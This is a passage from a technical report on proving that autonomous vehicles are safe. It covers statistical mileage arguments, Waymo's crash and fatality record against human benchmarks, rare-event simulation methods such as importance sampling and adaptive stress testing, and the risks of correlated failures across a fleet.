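n = ln(19 × (1 − θ)/θ) / (p − ε)

This comes to 69 million miles with θ at 90%, which is a quarter of RAND's figure, and 476 million with θ at 10%. With θ at 95% it is zero, because the assessor already believed the conclusion. This prior can't support a claim stricter than the engineering goal, however long the clean record.

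The saving therefore depends on how well the prior is justified. Zhao and colleagues suggest that confidence might come from a simple safety subsystem that can stop the car without machine learning, so that it can be verified by conventional means. Engineers would then set θ by looking at how many earlier systems that passed similar checks turned out to be free of dangerous faults. This is reasonable in the nuclear industry, where the method has been used for some time, but driverless cars have few predecessors to count.

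A single death after 69 million miles would reduce the assessor's worst-case probability that the car is as safe as a human driver from 95% to about two in a million. The conservative calculation allows for the possibility that a car that meets its goal is almost perfect, with one death in 10¹⁵ miles. In that case, a death after only 69 million miles would be nearly impossible unless the car had missed the goal.

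Zhao and colleagues also worked out how much of a record carries over to a new city or software version. Suppose a car has 69 million clean miles in one city, enough to support the claim there with θ at 90%. If the assessor is certain that a second city is no more dangerous for the car, the claim holds there with no further driving. At 99% certainty, the car needs another 19 million clean miles, and at 80% it needs 170 million. The last figure is larger than 69 million because the strong prior applied only to the first city, and the assessor is only 80% certain that the second is no more dangerous.

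Companies can also limit the risk while they gather evidence. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes a proposal called *confidence bootstrapping*, in which a company deploys in stages and uses safe operation so far to justify a limited amount of further operation.

### Waymo's record to June 2026

Waymo has published results for 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The results include every crash of the stated severity that involved a Waymo car, whoever was at fault.

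| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |

That is about 182 crashes with injuries, against an expected 1,023, and about three with serious injury or death, against an expected 58. Although three is a small number, the gap is too large for chance to explain. If we treat the benchmark as exact, the 95% range for the reduction in serious crashes is 85% to 99%.

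Waymo built its benchmark from police crash records and traffic volumes in the counties where it operates, including only passenger vehicles and excluding freeways. Because crashes are more common in dense districts, it weighted each area by its share of Waymo's own driving. It also counted crashed vehicles rather than crashes. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then collide, there is one crash per 200 miles but one crashed vehicle per 100 miles. A fleet's record counts the fleet's crashed vehicles, so comparing it with a benchmark that counted crashes would make the fleet look about twice as dangerous as it is.

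Waymo also raised the human injury rate, based on a federal estimate that 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police. The true share may vary by city. Without this correction, the benchmark would fall to about 2.6, and Waymo's reduction would fall from 82% to 74%. The comparison for serious crashes does not include such a correction.

### The IIHS study

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, made its own comparison. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) used the crash reports that companies had to file with NHTSA from July 2021 to December 2024. These included incidents as small as a car scraping its underside on the way into a parking lot, which no human driver would report. After removing duplicates, incidents off public roads and incidents with the automation switched off, they had 736 crashes. They read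 the description of each one and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police, settling disagreements by discussion. They counted the 22% of crashes for which their answer was "yes" or "maybe".

Waymo's cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, or 1.28 per million. Human drivers in the same urban areas had 4.06 per million, excluding freeways. Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with a 95% range of 60% to 75%. Its rate of injury crashes was 81% lower.

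The results varied by city. Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 3% higher in Austin. The Austin figure is based on only two crashes in just over half a million miles, so the true rate could be anywhere from an eighth of the human rate to almost four times the human rate. Waymo's later data from 21 million miles in Austin show 84% fewer injury crashes.

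The two benchmarks disagree in San Francisco. Teoh and colleagues put the human rate at 1.27 injury crashes per million miles, while Waymo's benchmark is 6.71. Part of the gap comes from Waymo's correction for unreported injuries. Most of the rest is probably due to geography, since Teoh and colleagues average over the whole urban area, while Waymo gives extra weight to the busy districts where its cars drive most. Waymo's approach seems fairer for its purpose, but the fivefold difference shows how much the human rate depends on how it is calculated. Waymo's own San Francisco rate of 0.67 would still be about half the lower human figure.

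### Deaths

At the 2024 national rate of 1.19 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would have had about 3.2 deaths over Waymo's 271.3 million miles. By the rule of three, even a record of no deaths over that distance would only have shown a rate below 1.1 per 100 million miles, barely under the national rate.

Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026) lists three fatal crashes involving Waymo cars, none of which appears to have been Waymo's fault. In San Francisco, a speeding car ran into several vehicles, including an empty Waymo. Humanoid Liability's *waymo 2025 incident tracker* dates that crash to January 19, 2025, and lists the Waymo as being at a red light. In Arizona, also in 2025, a motorcyclist hit a Waymo, landed in the road and died. In August 2026, a Waymo was one of the vehicles in a crash that killed a pedestrian in Dallas.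 The published data end in June and don't cover Dallas, so the 271.3 million miles include two known fatal crashes.

The national death rate is a poor benchmark for these two crashes, partly because it counts a crash differently from a fleet's record. The national rate divides deaths by the miles driven by all vehicles, so the San Francisco crash counts as one death even though it involved at least six vehicles. A fleet's record counts the whole crash even if only one of those vehicles belonged to the fleet. The national rate also includes driving on freeways and rural roads, as well as motorcycles, whose riders die at about 20 times the overall rate per mile.

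The IIHS study contains the raw numbers for a better benchmark. On non-freeway roads in Waymo's areas, human-driven vehicles were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes in about 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million miles, which is nearly twice the national death rate. This benchmark isn't ideal either, because it includes motorcycles and trucks and uses data from 2021 to 2024, and US roads have become safer since then.

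| Human benchmark, per 100 million miles | Expected in 271.3 million miles | Chance of two or fewer |
|---|---|---|
| National death rate for 2024, 1.19 | 3.2 | 37% |
| Fatal crash involvements on city roads, 2.2 | 6.0 | 6% |
| The same, if human drivers are now 15% safer | 5.1 | 12% |

Waymo's cars have probably been in fewer fatal crashes than human drivers would have been, but the evidence falls a little short of the usual 95% standard. With two events, the 95% range for Waymo's rate is 0.09 to 2.7 per 100 million miles, from a twenty-fifth of the city benchmark to slightly above it. Waymo says it hasn't driven far enough to test fatal crashes separately.

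That may already have changed. Two fatal crashes in 286 million miles would be enough against the city benchmark, or three in about 350 million. At 4 million miles a week, the fleet would have passed both distances by the end of November 2026.

Leaving out crashes that weren't Waymo's fault would mean leaving out crashes that weren't the counted driver's fault from the human benchmark too, and the data for that are much weaker. It would also ignore that safe driving includes avoiding other people's mistakes. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviewed 78 Waymo crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag, and found serious errors by other drivers in many of them.

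### Whether injury crashes predict fatal ones

Injury crashes are common enough to measure, so they could be used to estimate the change in deaths if a fall in injuries implied a similar fall in deaths. In the IIHS data, human-driven vehicles were in one fatal crash for about every 68 crashes with an injury or death. If the same ratio held for Waymo, its 182 injury crashes would correspond to two or three fatal crashes, and its vehicles were in two.

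Serious injuries fit less well. Combining Waymo's benchmark for serious crashes with the IIHS figure for fatal ones suggests that about one in ten serious crashes is fatal when humans drive. Waymo had about three crashes with serious injury or death, presumably including both fatal ones. If the human proportion applied, at least two of three such crashes would be fatal only about 3% of the time. This is weak evidence at best, because the numbers are tiny and calculations chosen after seeing the data tend to find patterns. But it suggests that the 95% reduction in serious crashes shouldn't be read as a 95% reduction in deaths.

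The ratio could differ in either direction. Speeding, drunkenness and unbelted passengers make human drivers' crashes deadlier. Waymo's system avoids the first two, and its riders have to wear seat belts. But a robotaxi waiting at a red light can do little about a car that hits it at high speed. As a company removes the crashes its own cars cause, other drivers cause a growing share of those that remain, and some of these will be severe.

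Rare perception failures are even harder to predict from injury statistics. If a system fails only when it meets an unusual object at high speed, the first crash from that cause may be fatal. Injury statistics therefore can't limit the estimated rate of such failures more tightly than the rule of three does.

### Changing software, new places and different miles

Waymo pools the results of all its software and hardware versions, but every calculation so far treats its miles as repeated trials of one unchanging car. The fleet had driven 170.7 million miles by December 2025, according to an earlier edition of Waymo's data page, so it drove 37% of its June 2026 total in the last six months. A software release can also introduce a new kind of failure, as one of Waymo's did with school buses. A release that has been on the road for four weeks has driven about 16 million miles. Driving that far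 without a death shows only that its death rate is below about 19 per 100 million miles, or 16 times the national rate. Claiming a lower rate for the new version requires assuming that it is much like the old one.

The published comparison also covers only city streets. Waymo has too few freeway miles for a separate analysis, and none of the five areas gets much snow. Matthew Raifman, a Berkeley researcher, told the Los Angeles Times that automated vehicles are probably quite a lot safer than human drivers in most conditions, but only where companies let them drive today.

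Miles driven on the same streets can still differ in risk. Crash rates are higher late at night, and Waymo couldn't adjust for the time of day because human traffic counts are annual averages. This may put Waymo at a disadvantage in the comparison, since 41% of its crashes in the IIHS study happened in the dark, compared with 27% for human drivers. But Waymo also has an advantage because its cars are newer, and newer cars tend to be safer. Waymo cites a study by the reinsurer Swiss Re that accounted for this. Over 25 million miles, Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers in general and 90% fewer than drivers of recent models, so newer vehicles explain little of the difference.

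A larger complication is that nearly half of the Waymo cars in the IIHS crashes were empty, so there were fewer people to injure. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) found that 66% of crashes caused an injury for human-driven vehicles, compared with 28% for driverless vehicles and 44% for driverless vehicles with passengers. Empty cars therefore accounted for about 42% of the gap between human-driven and driverless vehicles. They can't explain all of Waymo's advantage, because airbags deploy whether or not anyone is on board, and crashes with an airbag deployment fell by as much as injury crashes did.

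### Data that companies supply

Most of this evidence comes from the companies whose cars it describes. They have to report crashes to NHTSA and can face penalties if they don't, which probably makes serious omissions rare. But they also write the crash descriptions. Jang used a language model to classify crashes from these descriptions and checked the results against separate data on where the vehicles had touched. In 26 cases the contact data showed that the automated car had struck the other vehicle. The model classified only seven of those cases that way. Jang therefore relied on the contact data, which still showed that automated cars seldom run into the vehicle ahead.

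Missing details can matter even when every report is accurate. Salako and Muhammad consider a monitor that decides when a car should brake. It can fail by braking when there is no danger or by missing a real danger, and a log may record a failure without recording which kind it was. Salako and Muhammad show that an assessor who tries to assume the worst about the missing details can still reach dangerously optimistic conclusions.

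Changes in reporting rules also affect reported crash rates. In June 2025, NHTSA stopped requiring reports of many trivial contacts, which accounts for an unknown part of the drop in Waymo's reported crashes. The Los Angeles Times calculates that these fell from about 57 per million miles in 2023 to fewer than six in 2026. The comparison of injury crashes is less affected by the rule change.

The biggest gap in the public data is mileage. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) gives a crash rate only for Waymo, which publishes its driverless miles voluntarily. Amazon's robotaxi company Zoox had 18 crashes in California in roughly the first nine months of 2026, but without its mileage, that count can't show whether the fleet is very safe or dangerous.

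Tesla's robotaxis are an example of how little a small fleet's record can establish, even when its mileage is known. Tesla started its service in Austin in June 2025 and said in October that the cars had driven more than 250,000 miles there, with an employee on board. Waymo's benchmark for human drivers in Austin is 3.25 injury crashes per million miles, or about 0.8 in 250,000 miles. A fleet only as safe as those drivers would have had a 44% chance of no injury crashes over that distance. A single injury crash would have given a rate of four per million miles, with a 95% range from 0.1 to 22, which includes both the human rate in Austin and Waymo's, 0.52.

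The employee could also intervene, so the record didn't reflect the software alone. Until October 2026, the Austin service also stopped at 10 p.m., before some of the most dangerous hours to drive. With those conditions removed, Tesla would need about 920,000 miles without an injury crash to show that its cars do no worse than Austin's human drivers on injuries, and about 18 million miles without a serious-injury crash to show the same for serious injuries.

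## Finding and measuring rare failures in simulation

A new software release hasn't driven far enough after a month on the road to show that it rarely kills people. Its developer can simulate millions of miles before any passenger gets in. But if the simulated traffic is as uneventful as real traffic, the developer will learn nothing from nearly all of those miles.

### The cost of plain random simulation

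If each run has probability p of ending in a crash, n independent runs will produce np crashes on average. The usual estimate of p, crashes divided by runs, has a relative error of about

√((1 − p)/(np)) ≈ 1/√(np)

Estimating a car's crash rate with an error of 10% requires observing about 100 crashes in simulation, which takes about 100 million runs if one run in a million ends in a crash. The number of runs needed grows as the car improves, so a car that crashes a tenth as often needs ten times as many.

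Computing power helps only up to a point. *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues, 2018) describes a simulator that ran up to 30 times faster than real time on each processor. At the US death rate, 100 deaths occur in 8.4 billion miles of driving. Simulating that distance at an average of 30 miles per hour would take 1,000 processors about a year, and the test would have to be repeated for the next software release.

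### Importance sampling

*Importance sampling* makes dangerous conditions more common in the simulator than on the road, then corrects for having done so:

1. Engineers describe ordinary traffic by a distribution P, which gives the probability of each scenario x.
2. They choose a second distribution, q, in which dangerous scenarios are more common.
3. They draw n scenarios from q and simulate each one.
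4. They give each run a weight, the *likelihood ratio* w(x) = P(x)/q(x).
5. They add up the weights of the runs that crashed and divide by n.

As a formula, with c(x) equal to 1 for a crash and 0 otherwise:

p ≈ (1/n) Σ w(xᵢ) c(xᵢ)

A scenario that is 500 times as common in the simulator as in ordinary traffic counts for 1/500 as much, so the estimate is right on average. This holds as long as q gives a nonzero probability to every scenario that occurs in ordinary traffic and can cause a crash.

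In an invented example, another car cuts in front of the ADS. One cut-in in 1,000 leaves a very short gap. The ADS crashes after one in 1,000 of these short-gap cut-ins and never after the others, so the probability of a crash per cut-in, p, is one in a million. The engineers use a short gap in half of their simulation runs.

| Gap after the cut-in | Share in traffic | Share in the simulator | Weight |
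|---|---|---|---|
| Very short | 0.1% | 50% | 0.002 |
| Ordinary | 99.9% | 50% | 1.998 |

200,000 runs should produce about 100 crashes, each with a weight of 0.002. The weights add up to 0.2, and dividing by 200,000 gives an estimated crash probability of one in a million per run. The relative error is again about 10%, with 500 times fewer runs than plain simulation.

The ideal q would contain only crashes, in the proportions in which they really happen. Every run would then have a weight of exactly p, so a single run would be enough to find p. But as O'Kelly and colleagues point out, nobody can build this distribution without already knowing p.

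### When the sampling distribution is wrong

Now suppose the total crash rate is still one in a million, but half of the crashes follow cut-ins with an ordinary gap, perhaps because low sun blinds the camera. The engineers are convinced that short gaps are the problem, so they use a short gap in 99.9% of the runs.

Only 200 of 200,000 runs now have an ordinary gap, and the chance that at least one of them will crash is about 1 in 10,000. The estimate will therefore almost always be about half the true rate, even though it is based on around 100 crashes and has an apparent error of only 10%. If an ordinary-gap run does crash, its weight of 999 raises the estimate to about 5,000 times the true rate. This scheme needs about 500 times as many runs as plain simulation to reach the same accuracy.

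A rising number of simulated crashes is therefore no evidence that the estimate is improving. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026), which applies importance sampling to language models, warns of the same collapse.

A common safeguard is to draw a fixed share of the runs from ordinary traffic. Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, use this *defensive mixture*:

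q = α × (targeted distribution) + (1 − α) × P

No weight can then exceed 1/(1 − α). When α is one half, the limit is 2, so even a useless targeted distribution at most doubles the number of runs needed. Dietrich and colleagues also used the limit to derive an upper bound on the failure rate at a chosen confidence level.

The method's advantage over plain simulation depends on how well engineers can locate the failures. In a cruise-control test with a few variables, failures were concentrated in a small region, and the method's upper bound on the failure rate approached the true rate much faster than the standard bound. In a test of a simulated drone with a 12-dimensional state, the true rate was about 1.37%, and a million runs gave an upper bound of 1.38%, barely better than the 1.43% from plain simulation. Failures in both tests were common compared with road deaths.

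Problems with many dimensions are harder because the weight of a run is a product, with one factor for each random choice in it:

w = (P₁/q₁) × (P₂/q₂) × (P₃/q₃) × …

Suppose a simulation makes 100 yes-or-no choices, and engineers raise the chance of "yes" in each from 50% to 60%. If these choices are unrelated to crashes, estimating the crash probability then takes 59 times as many runs. With 500 such choices, the factor is about 700 million. Good samplers therefore have to keep the original probabilities for most of the traffic. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer, 2024) takes a step in this direction by making each disturbance depend on the current situation.

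### Learning where the danger is

O'Kelly and colleagues used simulation results to choose q. The *cross-entropy method* runs a batch of scenarios, picks out the most dangerous 1% or so, shifts q towards them and repeats. They tested it on a simulated 2-kilometre stretch of highway in California, with five other cars surrounding the car under test. Neural networks trained on videos of real traffic controlled the other cars, and the search covered about 500 dimensions. The event of interest was a very short *time to collision*, the time until two vehicles would hit each other if neither changed speed or direction.

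The method produced 2 to 20 times as many dangerous events as plain simulation, but this overstates how many runs it saved. For the rarest event in the test of a lidar-based driving program, 100,000 runs from the learned distribution gave about as precise an estimate as 250,000 plain runs, but learning the distribution had already taken 500,000 runs. The method did better with a camera-based program. Learning took only 20,000 runs, and the next 50,000 gave a standard error less than half that of 50,000 plain runs.

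*Neural Bridge Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (Sinha, O'Kelly and colleagues, 2020) breaks a small probability into a product of larger ones. A one-in-a-million chance, for example, is six successive one-in-ten chances, each of which takes few runs to estimate. The method moves the scenarios in stages from ordinary conditions to failures. At each stage, a neural network reshapes the old and new distributions so that they overlap more, which makes the ratio between them easier to measure. In theory, estimating a one-in-a-million event takes about four times as many runs as estimating a one-in-a-thousand event, compared with a thousand times as many in plain simulation.

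The table gives typical relative errors, calculated from the reported mean squared errors. For each problem, every method used the same number of simulations. *Multilevel splitting* is an older method that also works in stages.

| Simulated system | Failure rate | Plain simulation | Multilevel splitting | Neural bridge sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car climbing a hill | 16 per million | 49% | 74% | 31% |
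| Rocket landing | 23 per million | 105% | 18% | 10% |
| Racing program A | 25 per million | 104% | 101% | 48% |
| Racing program B | 9.5 per million | 98% | 90% | 35% |

On the hill-climbing problem, multilevel splitting did worse than plain simulation because the failures lay in an oddly shaped region that it explored badly. Neural bridge sampling had the smallest error on all four problems, but an error of 48% is still large.

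Average scores can also be a poor guide to the risk of disaster. Of the two racing programs, program A averaged 903 points and program B 899, yet program A was about 2.6 times as likely to end a race with a disastrous score of 150 or less.

### The curse of rarity

The same shortage of crashes makes it hard to train a neural network to create dangerous traffic. Liu and Feng (2024), in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, call this the *curse of rarity*: safety-critical events are so rare that most of the data contain very little information about them. They argue that the problem arises whether or not the distribution of these events has a long tail.

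Their theorem concerns the *gradient*, the average adjustment that a batch of examples makes to a network's settings. Let Y be the adjustment from one example, μ its average, and ρ the share of examples that are safety-critical. Suppose that the adjustments from ordinary examples average out to zero. Engineers can then replace them with zeros, which leaves μ unchanged and removes noise. The theorem adds an assumption, that the average of Y² is the same for critical examples as for all examples. It follows that

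Var(critical only) = ρE[Y²] − μ² ≤ ρ(E[Y²] − μ²) = ρ × Var(all)

or, turned round, that the variance with all the examples is at least 1/ρ times as large. If one example in a million is critical, the ordinary ones multiply the variance by a million or more. Liu and Feng describe this growth as exponential, but only because they measure rarity on a logarithmic scale, on which one in a million is 6. The variance is simply proportional to 1/ρ.

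The factor of 1/ρ depends heavily on the assumption about Y². Liu and Feng argue that it roughly holds at the start of training, when a network's settings are random and it responds to all examples in much the same way. Later, a network that already handles ordinary traffic well may barely adjust in response to ordinary examples. If Y² for these examples averages a ten-thousandth of its value for critical ones, the factor falls from a million to about 100.

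The zero-average condition also better suits networks that only have to learn how to endanger a car in a simulator, since they gain little from quiet traffic. Developers can't discard examples of quiet traffic when training a network to drive, because it has to learn ordinary driving too.

An earlier version of the paper, *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (2022), explains that the critical set needs near misses, in which the car avoided a crash, as well as crashes. If every example ended in a crash, training could penalise what the car did but couldn't reward the actions that would have prevented the crash. Even a recording of a crash may contain long stretches before anything dangerous happens, and these belong with the ordinary data.

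### Dense reinforcement learning

*Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2023) applies this idea. In its simulator, the other cars normally behave like the human drivers in recorded traffic. A neural network determines when one of them should make a dangerous move, such as a sudden lane change, and with what probability. P and q are equal at all other moments, so the factors for those moments in the weight are 1, and the number of dimensions is much less of a problem.

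The network learns by *reinforcement learning*, in which a program tries actions and adjusts towards those that earn a higher reward. Here the reward is higher when the estimated crash rate has less variance. Training used only the time steps that were critical according to a danger score, which left out 99.78% of all time steps in the basic highway test.

| Setting | Runs needed in ordinary traffic | Runs needed with the trained network |
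|---|---|---|
| 400 metres of two-lane highway | 190 million | 91,000 |
| 25 kilometres of three-lane highway | 1.7 million | 1,800 |
| Roundabout | 8.9 million | 3,760 |
| Real car on a highway test track | 25 million | 156 |
| Real car on an urban test track | 21 million | 117 |

The table shows how many runs are needed to estimate the crash rate to within 30%, not counting those used to train the network. In the last two rows, a real car running open-source driving software drove on an empty track while its computer received virtual traffic. About a hundred tests can be enough because the car crashes often in these tests and each crash has a tiny weight in the estimate.

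Feng and colleagues checked the two-lane highway result against 234 million simulations of ordinary traffic. The raw crash rate was about 20,000 times higher with the trained network, but after weighting, the rates for each type of crash matched within the precision of the test. They also trained a version of the network on data collected under its own current strategy. This version produced more and more crashes during training but underestimated the crash rate.

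### Methods that find failures without measuring them

Engineers who want to fix a car may care more about how it crashes than how often. *Falsification* means searching for any failure. On a busy road this can be too easy, because an oncoming car can always swerve into the lane at the last moment. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) therefore searches for the most likely path to a failure.

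In *adaptive stress testing*, a search program controls everything random in the simulation, such as a pedestrian's acceleration or the error in a sensor reading. At each step the program loses points, with a larger loss for a less likely disturbance. In *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koren, Alsaif and colleagues, 2019), it loses another 10,000 points if a run ends without a crash, plus 1,000 for each metre between the car and the pedestrian at the end. Over many runs, reinforcement learning steers the program towards crashes that need only small, ordinary disturbances.

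Koren and colleagues tested a simple driving model approaching a crosswalk at 25 miles per hour, from three starting positions. One test exposed a real flaw in the car, which ignored pedestrians until they had stepped off the curb. In the other two, the search found crashes in which the pedestrian turned into the car's path, which gave the designers nothing to fix. Corso, Du and colleagues (2019) report in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* that the method tends to find unavoidable crashes and to keep finding the same type. They found more varied crashes by building knowledge about driving into the search.

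Lee and colleagues, who developed the method on an aircraft collision-avoidance system, also describe a version that looks for situations in which one system fails and another doesn't. Comparing a new software release with the old one in this way could expose problems that the old release didn't have, such as the one that Waymo's August 2025 release caused around school buses. Finding that problem would require a simulator that includes stopped school buses.

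Until recently, researchers had mostly tried these searches on simple driving models. Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, used them on commercial planning software from Torc Robotics, a driverless-truck company that helped fund the work. In the simulation, a car cut in front of the truck while the search program added errors to the truck's estimate of the car's position.

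Plain simulation found no collision in 2,000 runs, which by the rule of three shows only that the collision rate was below 0.15%. Adaptive stress testing caused a collision in 94.6% of 300 runs, but these collisions all followed a similar pattern. They also depended on errors that were much less probable than those produced by *diffusion-based failure sampling*, the other method the team tried.

Diffusion-based failure sampling generates sequences of position errors using the same kind of network as many image generators. It simulates a batch of sequences, keeps the 30% that brought the vehicles closest together, retrains the network on those and repeats. This produced collisions in only nine of 300 runs, but they were more varied. In four of the nine, the truck could not have braked hard enough to avoid the collision. Warner and colleagues attribute the other five to the planner.

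Neither 94.6% nor nine in 300 is an estimate of how often the truck would crash. Despite the paper's title, Warner and colleagues didn't weight the results to get one. Even the probability of the most likely crash wouldn't be enough to estimate the overall crash rate, because thousands of slightly less likely crashes could together be far more common.

This test also included only one kind of error, random shifts in the position of a car that the truck had detected. In the fault-injection study by Nascimento and colleagues, errors that left vehicles off the list did the most harm.

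### Extrapolating from near misses

Near misses are much more common than crashes, and both simulators and road sensors can record them. But as *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* (2026) notes, a count of near misses doesn't by itself give the probability of a crash. *Extreme value theory*, the statistics of unusually large or small values, is one way to extrapolate from near misses to that probability.

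Let X be the time to collision with a minus sign, so that larger values are more dangerous and zero is a crash. Analysts pick a high threshold u and count anything beyond it as a near miss. For a wide range of distributions, values beyond a high enough threshold approximately follow a *generalised Pareto distribution*:

P(X > x | X > u) ≈ (1 + ξ(x − u)/σ)^(−1/ξ)

Here σ sets the scale and ξ the shape. The distribution has a heavy tail if ξ is positive, is exponential if ξ is zero, and has an upper limit if ξ is negative. Analysts fit σ and ξ to the near misses, then set x to zero to estimate the share of near misses that would become crashes.

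That share is very sensitive to ξ. The table uses invented values, with a near miss defined as a time to collision below 1.5 seconds and σ set to 0.2 seconds.

| ξ | Near misses with less than 1 second left | Near misses that become crashes |
|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 5.6% | 1 in 1 million |
| 0 | 8.2% | 1 in 1,800 |
| 0.1 | 10.7% | 1 in 270 |

Among 100 near misses, these three shapes predict that about six, eight and eleven, respectively, will have less than a second left. Those counts are too close to tell the shapes apart, yet their predictions for crashes differ by a factor of almost 4,000. With 10,000 near misses, the usual fitting method would narrow ξ to within about 0.02, but the result would still depend on the formula holding down to zero.

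The method also assumes that the near misses are independent, that conditions don't change during the study, and that a crash is a more extreme case of whatever produces near misses. The last assumption is plausible when two drivers both brake late, but much less plausible when a car never detects a pedestrian. Most recorded near misses come from encounters in which somebody reacted, so they may contain no information about how often nobody reacts.

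*Real-time risk estimation for active road safety* (2024) applies the approach to sensor data from Waymo's automated cars, fitting a related distribution to the shortest time to collision for each pair of vehicles in conflict. It mostly measures the risk of the surrounding traffic, so it isn't a safety test of Waymo's software. *Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts* (2026) fits the generalised Pareto distribution to near misses from simulated traffic. It cites earlier studies in which extreme value methods predicted crash frequencies more accurately than regression.

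### What the simulator leaves out

Every probability in these methods depends on P, the distribution that describes ordinary traffic. Engineers have to estimate P from data, which are scarcest for the rare conditions that matter most. Suppose a car crashes only if the driver ahead brakes at least five standard deviations harder than average, where braking follows a normal distribution and the standard deviation is the engineers' estimate. If that estimate is about a tenth too low, the true crash rate is roughly ten times the rate they calculate. Running more simulations would make the calculated rate more precise but would not correct this error.

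Importance sampling can't correct this, because P is the numerator of every weight. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections* (2025) models accident rates for automated vehicles and similarly acknowledges that some of the model's parameters may stay hard to estimate because they concern very rare events.

An event that the model doesn't include has zero probability in the simulation. If no simulated truck ever overturns, searching can't reveal what the car does when it meets an overturned truck. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that they assume P is known, so they can find only failures that occur in the modelled world. They warn that a gap between this world and the real one could make people overconfident.

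The simulation models leave out much of what happens in real driving. Feng and colleagues cite a scheme that divides a driving scenario into six layers, but their simulations mainly vary two, the shape of the road and the vehicles moving on it. Weather and temporary changes such as roadworks belong to other layers. In Koren and colleagues' simulations, pedestrians accelerate at random and, on average, keep walking in a straight line whether or not they have noticed the car. One of Waymo's school bus violations in Austin began with a wrong answer from a remote worker, which a simulation without remote workers could not have produced.

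Sensors are also difficult to simulate. O'Kelly and colleagues fed their camera-based program with images from a video-game engine, and such images may not confuse a neural network in the same ways that real glare or dirt does. Many other tests give the planner a list of objects instead of images. Volvo's simulations of the Tempe crash assumed ideal sensors.

Few of these studies compare simulated crash rates with real ones. Feng and colleagues' check against 234 million runs shows that their shortcut gives the same results as their simulator, but it doesn't test whether the simulator matches real driving. Their track tests used a real car but virtual traffic. Warner and colleagues say they didn't explore the gap between simulation and reality.

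A large operator could make such a comparison for the more common crashes. At its recent rates, Waymo has roughly 140 injury crashes a year, enough to check a simulator's prediction to within about 17%. Agreement would be useful evidence, but it wouldn't validate the simulator for fatal crashes, which may have different causes.

DNV, a company that certifies ships and industrial equipment, recommends in its article *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI* (2026) that any simulated failure rate be stated with its assumptions, so that others can challenge them. A failure found by a search depends less on those assumptions. Engineers can reproduce it on a test track and fix it even if they don't know how often it would happen.

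## When one fault affects a whole fleet

Cars in a fleet share software, maps, a data network and the remote staff who help them, so if one car mishandles a situation, the others will probably mishandle it too. The usual calculations of test mileage describe a fleet badly because they treat every mile as a separate trial.

Waymo issued its first recall in February 2024, after two of its cars hit the same truck in Phoenix within minutes of each other, according to The Independent's *Driverless Waymo taxis blocked from working in new cities after accidents* (2024). Because the cars ran identical software, we should expect a third to do the same, whereas two human drivers hitting the same truck would be little evidence about the next driver.

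### The arithmetic of correlated failures

Suppose a fleet has N cars, and each has a probability p of stopping in the road on a given day. The *correlation* r between two cars is 0 if they fail independently and 1 if they always fail together. The average number of stopped cars is Np whatever r is. The variance, which measures how widely the daily number spreads around that average, does depend on r:

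variance = N p(1 − p)[1 + (N − 1)r]

When r is 0, the bracket equals 1 and the formula gives the variance for independent cars. The second term in the bracket arises because each car forms a pair with each of the N − 1 others. In a fleet of 1,000 cars, a correlation of only 0.01 makes the variance about 11 times as large as it would be if the cars were independent.

The table compares three invented fleets of 1,000 cars. Each fleet averages one stop a day in total. In the second fleet, a shared fault occurs one day in 1,000 and gives each car a 10% chance of stopping. In the third, a shared fault occurs one day in 100,000 and stops every car. All other stops are independent.

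| Fleet | Average stops per day | r | Variance | Days with 80 or more stopped cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shared fault | 1 | 0 | 1.0 | Practically never |
| Shared fault stops about a tenth of the cars | 1 | 0.0098 | 10.8 | One in about 3 years |
| Shared fault stops every car | 1 | 0.0100 | 11.0 | One in about 270 years |

The last two fleets have nearly the same average and variance but very different worst days. An operator therefore needs to know what its cars share, as well as how strongly their failures correlate.

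Correlated stops don't average out in a larger fleet. If 100,000 cars stopped independently, the fleet would have about 100 stops a day, with a standard deviation of 10. If r, the correlation between cars, is 0.01, the standard deviation is 316.

Correlation also weakens the evidence from road testing. If r is 0.01, a day's driving by 1,000 cars gives roughly as much information about p as a day's driving by 91 independent cars. The 0.01 is an invented value, and the correlation for serious crashes may be much lower.

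Human drivers' crashes aren't fully independent either, since an ice storm can cause dozens in one morning. But drivers differ in caution, experience and eyesight, so only some of them crash on the same ice.

### The San Francisco power outage

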